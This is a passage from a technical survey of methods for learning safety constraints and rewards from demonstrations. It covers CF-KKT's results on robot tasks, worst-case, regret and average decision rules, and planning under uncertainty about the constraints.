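In the same work, Zhang and colleagues learn constraints whose form is unknown. Their method, CF-KKT, applies the argument from forgone paths to simulated behaviour. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, changes the controls at random in 64 ways, and predicts the outcomes with a learned model of how the robot moves. It keeps the versions that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator, counting an estimate of later reward. If the demonstrator was globally optimal and the models were exact, each of these versions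 must break the constraint at some step.

The method then trains a neural network to treat the simulated improvements as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed, while roughly satisfying the optimality conditions. The assumptions don't hold exactly, but on every task, at least 92% of the simulated improvements broke the true constraint somewhere.

They compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE on five robot tasks. Both methods had about 50,000 recorded steps from safe demonstrators. ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from other, possibly unsafe policies to learn its constraint. The table shows the average number of violations per 1,000 steps, and what share of the other policies' steps the true constraint and CF-KKT's constraint each allow.

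| Robot and limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Truly allowed | Allowed by CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every task, though results varied a lot between training runs. It earned more reward on the second and third tasks and less on the other three.

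CF-KKT's constraint was too strict overall, allowing fewer steps than the true one on all five tasks, yet the robots still broke the limits. This was partly because the network ranked some forbidden states as safer than permitted ones. Another reason may be that the robots did not check the constraint as they moved. The researchers used it only to remove forbidden steps from the recordings before training a policy on the rest.

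Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on each source of information separately. The network trained only on the optimality conditions was usually too loose. For example, it allowed 69% of the walker's steps, when only 26% were permissible. The network trained only on the simulated improvements rejected every recorded step on every task. With that network, the half-cheetah and the walker never broke their limits, but they earned no reward. The ant with a joint-speed limit did worse, with 163 violations in 1,000 steps, perhaps because it had no permitted recordings to learn to walk from.

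The researchers ran a second comparison in four simulated mazes, where a planner used each learned constraint as a map. The moving point spent between 14% and 21% of its time inside forbidden regions with ICSDICE's maps, and between 4% and 9% with CF-KKT's. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6% in one maze, because the controller cut corners when following the planned route. A system therefore needs a margin for imprecise movement as well as for errors in the constraint.

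### Three constraints and a shortcut

A system that keeps every constraint consistent with the evidence needs a rule for choosing what to do. Suppose three constraints fit the evidence equally well, and one forbids a shortcut while the other two allow it. The shortcut gives a reward of 10 if it is allowed and −100 if it is forbidden, while a long route gives 6 in either case. The system can also ask first, which lowers the reward by 1, and then take the shortcut if it is allowed and the long route if it isn't.

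*Regret* is how much less reward an option gives than the best option under the same constraint. Asking leads to the best route under every constraint, so its regret is always the penalty for asking.

| Option | Shortcut allowed | Shortcut forbidden | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −100 | −100 | 106 | −26.67 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
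| Ask first | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7.67 |

The long route has the best worst-case payoff. Asking has the smallest regret and the highest average payoff. The shortcut is worst on all three measures, but a system that acts on a single constraint may well take it. Two of the three constraints allow the shortcut, so a system that picks one at random would take it two times out of three, and a system that follows the majority would always take it. A system that prefers the least restrictive constraint would also take it, if the three constraints differ only on the shortcut.

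The worst-payoff rule requires no probabilities, only a set that contains the true constraint. But it considers only the worst outcome of each option. A system using it would choose the long route even if the forbidden shortcut had a payoff of 5 instead of −100. In this example, the system would also never ask a question if asking reduced its payoff even slightly, because in the worst case the answer is no and it must take the long route anyway.

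Minimising the largest regret doesn't require probabilities either, and it takes into account what the system could gain by asking a question. In this example, it means asking whenever the question adds a loss of less than 4. But the system must compare losses under different constraints on a single scale. Regret also measures each option against the best one available, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is selected.

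The average requires a probability for each constraint. Equal weights depend on how the observer counts the constraints. If the two constraints that allow the shortcut differ only about a place that neither route enters, the observer could count them as one, and the probability that the shortcut is forbidden would rise from one third to one half. Asking would still be the best choice, with an average of 7 against 6 for the long route.

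If we call this probability p, the averages are 10 − 110p for the shortcut, 6 for the long route and 9 − 4p for asking. Asking is best whenever p is between about 0.9% and 75%. Two observers with very different priors can therefore agree on what to do, even though more demonstrations of the same kind would not make them agree on p.

### Robust choice from a set of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply a worst-case rule to the related problem of an unknown reward. They note that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits and then act as if it were the true one, with no estimate of how badly this could turn out. Their alternative is to choose the output x that solves

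minimise over x the maximum over r of loss(r, x),

where r ranges over every reward that fits the evidence, and the loss measures how badly x would perform if r were the true reward. They use the worst case because the evidence gives them only a set of rewards, with no probabilities.

In their example, Alice assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle that appear along a road. The learner doesn't know these values, but has six pieces of evidence about them, such as which of two journeys she prefers. It has to estimate how much more she would value a policy of always moving right than one of always moving left. The true difference is 0.39, but across all the rewards that fit the evidence, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02.

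The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64, if it falls at one end of the range and the truth is at the other. The robust estimate was off by only 0.19, but the learner could not have known that. Because the range includes zero, the learner also cannot tell from the evidence which policy Alice prefers.

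Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with a manageable number of samples, their algorithm's loss is very likely to be at most the smallest possible worst-case loss plus a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many samples. The theorem assumes that some reward satisfies all the evidence with a little room to spare. In Alice's case, more samples of the same evidence would reduce only the tolerance, and the 0.82 would remain until the learner had a new kind of evidence. The algorithm covers only problems like this one, in which the learner has to estimate the difference in value between two policies.

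The loss also has to match how the system will use the estimate. For a cap between 0.88 and 1, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.94, but a system that used action 2 that often would break every cap below 0.94. If the aim is to stay within the cap, the robust choice is 0.88. Even if only 0.88 and 1 fitted the evidence, 0.94 would still have the smallest worst-case error, although the observer would know it was wrong.

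### When the worst case rules out nearly everything

A common objection to worst-case rules is that they can leave a system with almost nothing it may do. On a grid with no assumptions about shape, only the visited cells are guaranteed safe, so a robot following such a rule can only retrace the demonstrators' steps. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, argue that satisfying every possible constraint is impossible in most realistic settings. In a cluttered home, a robot arm's path could be guaranteed safe only if earlier demonstrations had pressed against each of the many obstacles around it. The guaranteed-safe regions may also be disconnected, with no guaranteed-safe path between them.

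Under the worst-payoff rule, a single far-fetched possibility can determine what the system does. If we add a fourth possible constraint to the shortcut example, one that forbids both routes and has a payoff of −100 for breaking it, each route's worst payoff becomes −100. If staying at home pays 0, the system will then stay at home, however unlikely the fourth constraint is.

When a system can't find a safe plan, staying put may be reasonable. For example, when CoCoRL found no plan inside its safe hull, the car waited at the junction. But waiting isn't always possible, and it isn't always safe, as on a motorway. Failing to find a plan does show that the system needs more information, and it can then ask about the constraints that block the most useful plan.

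Another response is to shrink the set by assuming more, for example that the forbidden region is a single box. But if there are two boxes, a plan that is safe under this assumption can still enter the second one.

### Planning under a belief

Chou and colleagues require a plan to satisfy most of the constraints that fit the demonstrations, rather than all of them. They describe the unknown forbidden region by a list of numbers, such as the positions of the sides of a box, and recover every combination of these numbers that satisfies the optimality conditions for the demonstrations. Their procedure finds the largest block of combinations that all fit, removes it, and repeats until no fitting combinations are left. They prove that when the forbidden region is a union of boxes, this procedure finds the whole set in a finite number of rounds.

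They then turn the set into a *belief*, a probability distribution over the constraints in it. In their experiments, every combination that fits is equally likely, so the probability that a plan is safe is the share of the set, by volume, under which the plan breaks no rule. A planner can look for the lowest-cost plan whose probability of being safe is at least, say, 95%. It can also choose the plan most likely to be safe, or the one with the lowest ratio of cost to that probability.

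Suppose a drone has to fly over a wall that is between 2 and 6 metres high, with every height in between equally likely. At 6 metres it is certain to clear the wall, at 5 metres it has a 75% chance, and at 4 metres a 50% chance. If the energy used is the square of the height, dividing it by the chance of clearing the wall gives 36 at 6 metres, 33.3 at 5 and 32 at 4. The ratio rule therefore picks 4 metres. This can make sense if the drone will detect the wall in time to try a higher path. If it would crash, the planner should require a high probability of safety instead.

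Calculating the probability exactly is usually too hard, so the computer adds up the volumes of a limited number of blocks in which the plan is safe. This sum can underestimate the probability that the plan is safe, but never overestimates it. Any plan that passes the test therefore meets the required probability under the belief, though the test may reject a more efficient plan that also meets it.

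In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. Because the weight was unknown, the safe limit on its motors was also uncertain. Seven unknown numbers had to be inferred from a single demonstration, and no plan could satisfy every possible constraint and still arrive on time. The planner produced a route over every possible obstacle, at some risk of overloading the motors, and prepared alternative plans in case sensors detected an overload. It averaged 0.54 violations over constraints drawn at random from the set of possible constraints. A planner that added randomly sampled constraints until no plan could satisfy them all averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only what was guaranteed unsafe averaged 9.10.

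A second test shows that a planner that insists on certainty can do much worse than one that plans under the belief. Five demonstrations had revealed five obstacles in a maze but little about their size, and the quadcopter could see only 2 metres ahead. Planning under the belief had an average cost of 1.28. A planner that entered only places guaranteed to be safe had a cost of 6.29, and an optimistic planner that explored a likely dead end had an average cost of 5.51.

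The quadcopter could take this approach without crashing because its planner used a simplified model of its motion to avoid every state from which a collision would be unavoidable. It could therefore fly up to an undetermined passage, inspect it, and turn back if it was blocked. This is a good answer to the objection that worst-case rules forbid almost everything, but only for constraints that sensors can detect, such as walls, and not for unposted rules.

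The third test allowed for mistakes in the assumed shape. A robot arm with an incomplete model of a shelf bumped into a box missing from that model. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the bump, so the learner assumed two boxes and planned again. The arm reached its goal with a total movement of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. Learning by collision is reasonable for a shelf, but not for anything fragile or dangerous.

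Both quadcopter tests are limited because the researchers drew the true constraints from the same uniform distribution that the planner assumed. In practice, a plan that the planner calculates to be safe with 95% probability may be much less safe, because the probabilities within the identified set come from the prior. A planner can guard against this by checking that the plan meets the required probability of safety under each of several priors.

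### Choosing a level of confidence

Someone who uses a learned constraint may want to choose how cautious it is. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that takes a confidence level, such as 90%, and is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

For each possible journey, the method estimates the probability that people would judge it safe. It represents its uncertainty about this probability with a *beta distribution*, a distribution over values between 0 and 1. Earlier methods used the average of such a distribution. For 90% confidence, this method instead uses the value that the true probability has a 90% chance of exceeding.

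With more data, this value moves closer to the average. Suppose the evidence about a journey gives a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1. Its average is 0.90 and its 90% confidence value is 0.77. Ten times as much evidence of the same kind gives parameters of 90 and 10, which keeps the average at 0.90 but raises the confidence value to 0.86. The method in effect applies a safety margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates, whereas the threshold in Scobee and Sastry's search is fixed.

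The researchers tested the method on the same kinds of robot and motorway tasks as in the benchmark, with noise added to the robots' movements, and required 70% confidence. The violation rate fell below 30% on every robot task but the pendulum, one of five, where the method still did better than its rivals. On the walker task, the researchers compared confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and found that higher confidence brought fewer violations but less reward.

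These violation rates are only indirect evidence that the confidence levels are accurate. A 70% confidence level means a 70% chance that the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of journeys that break the true constraint. A policy can stay within the true constraint even if the learned one is too loose, because its journeys may never enter the places where the two differ.

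The method also helps the user judge whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a target for the reward. If the policy falls short of the target, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept lower confidence. On the walker task at 80% confidence, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, while the violation rate ended below 20% each time. Higher reward targets also needed more demonstrations. Extra demonstrations help in this way only if they contain new information about the constraint, which more of the same behaviour may not provide.
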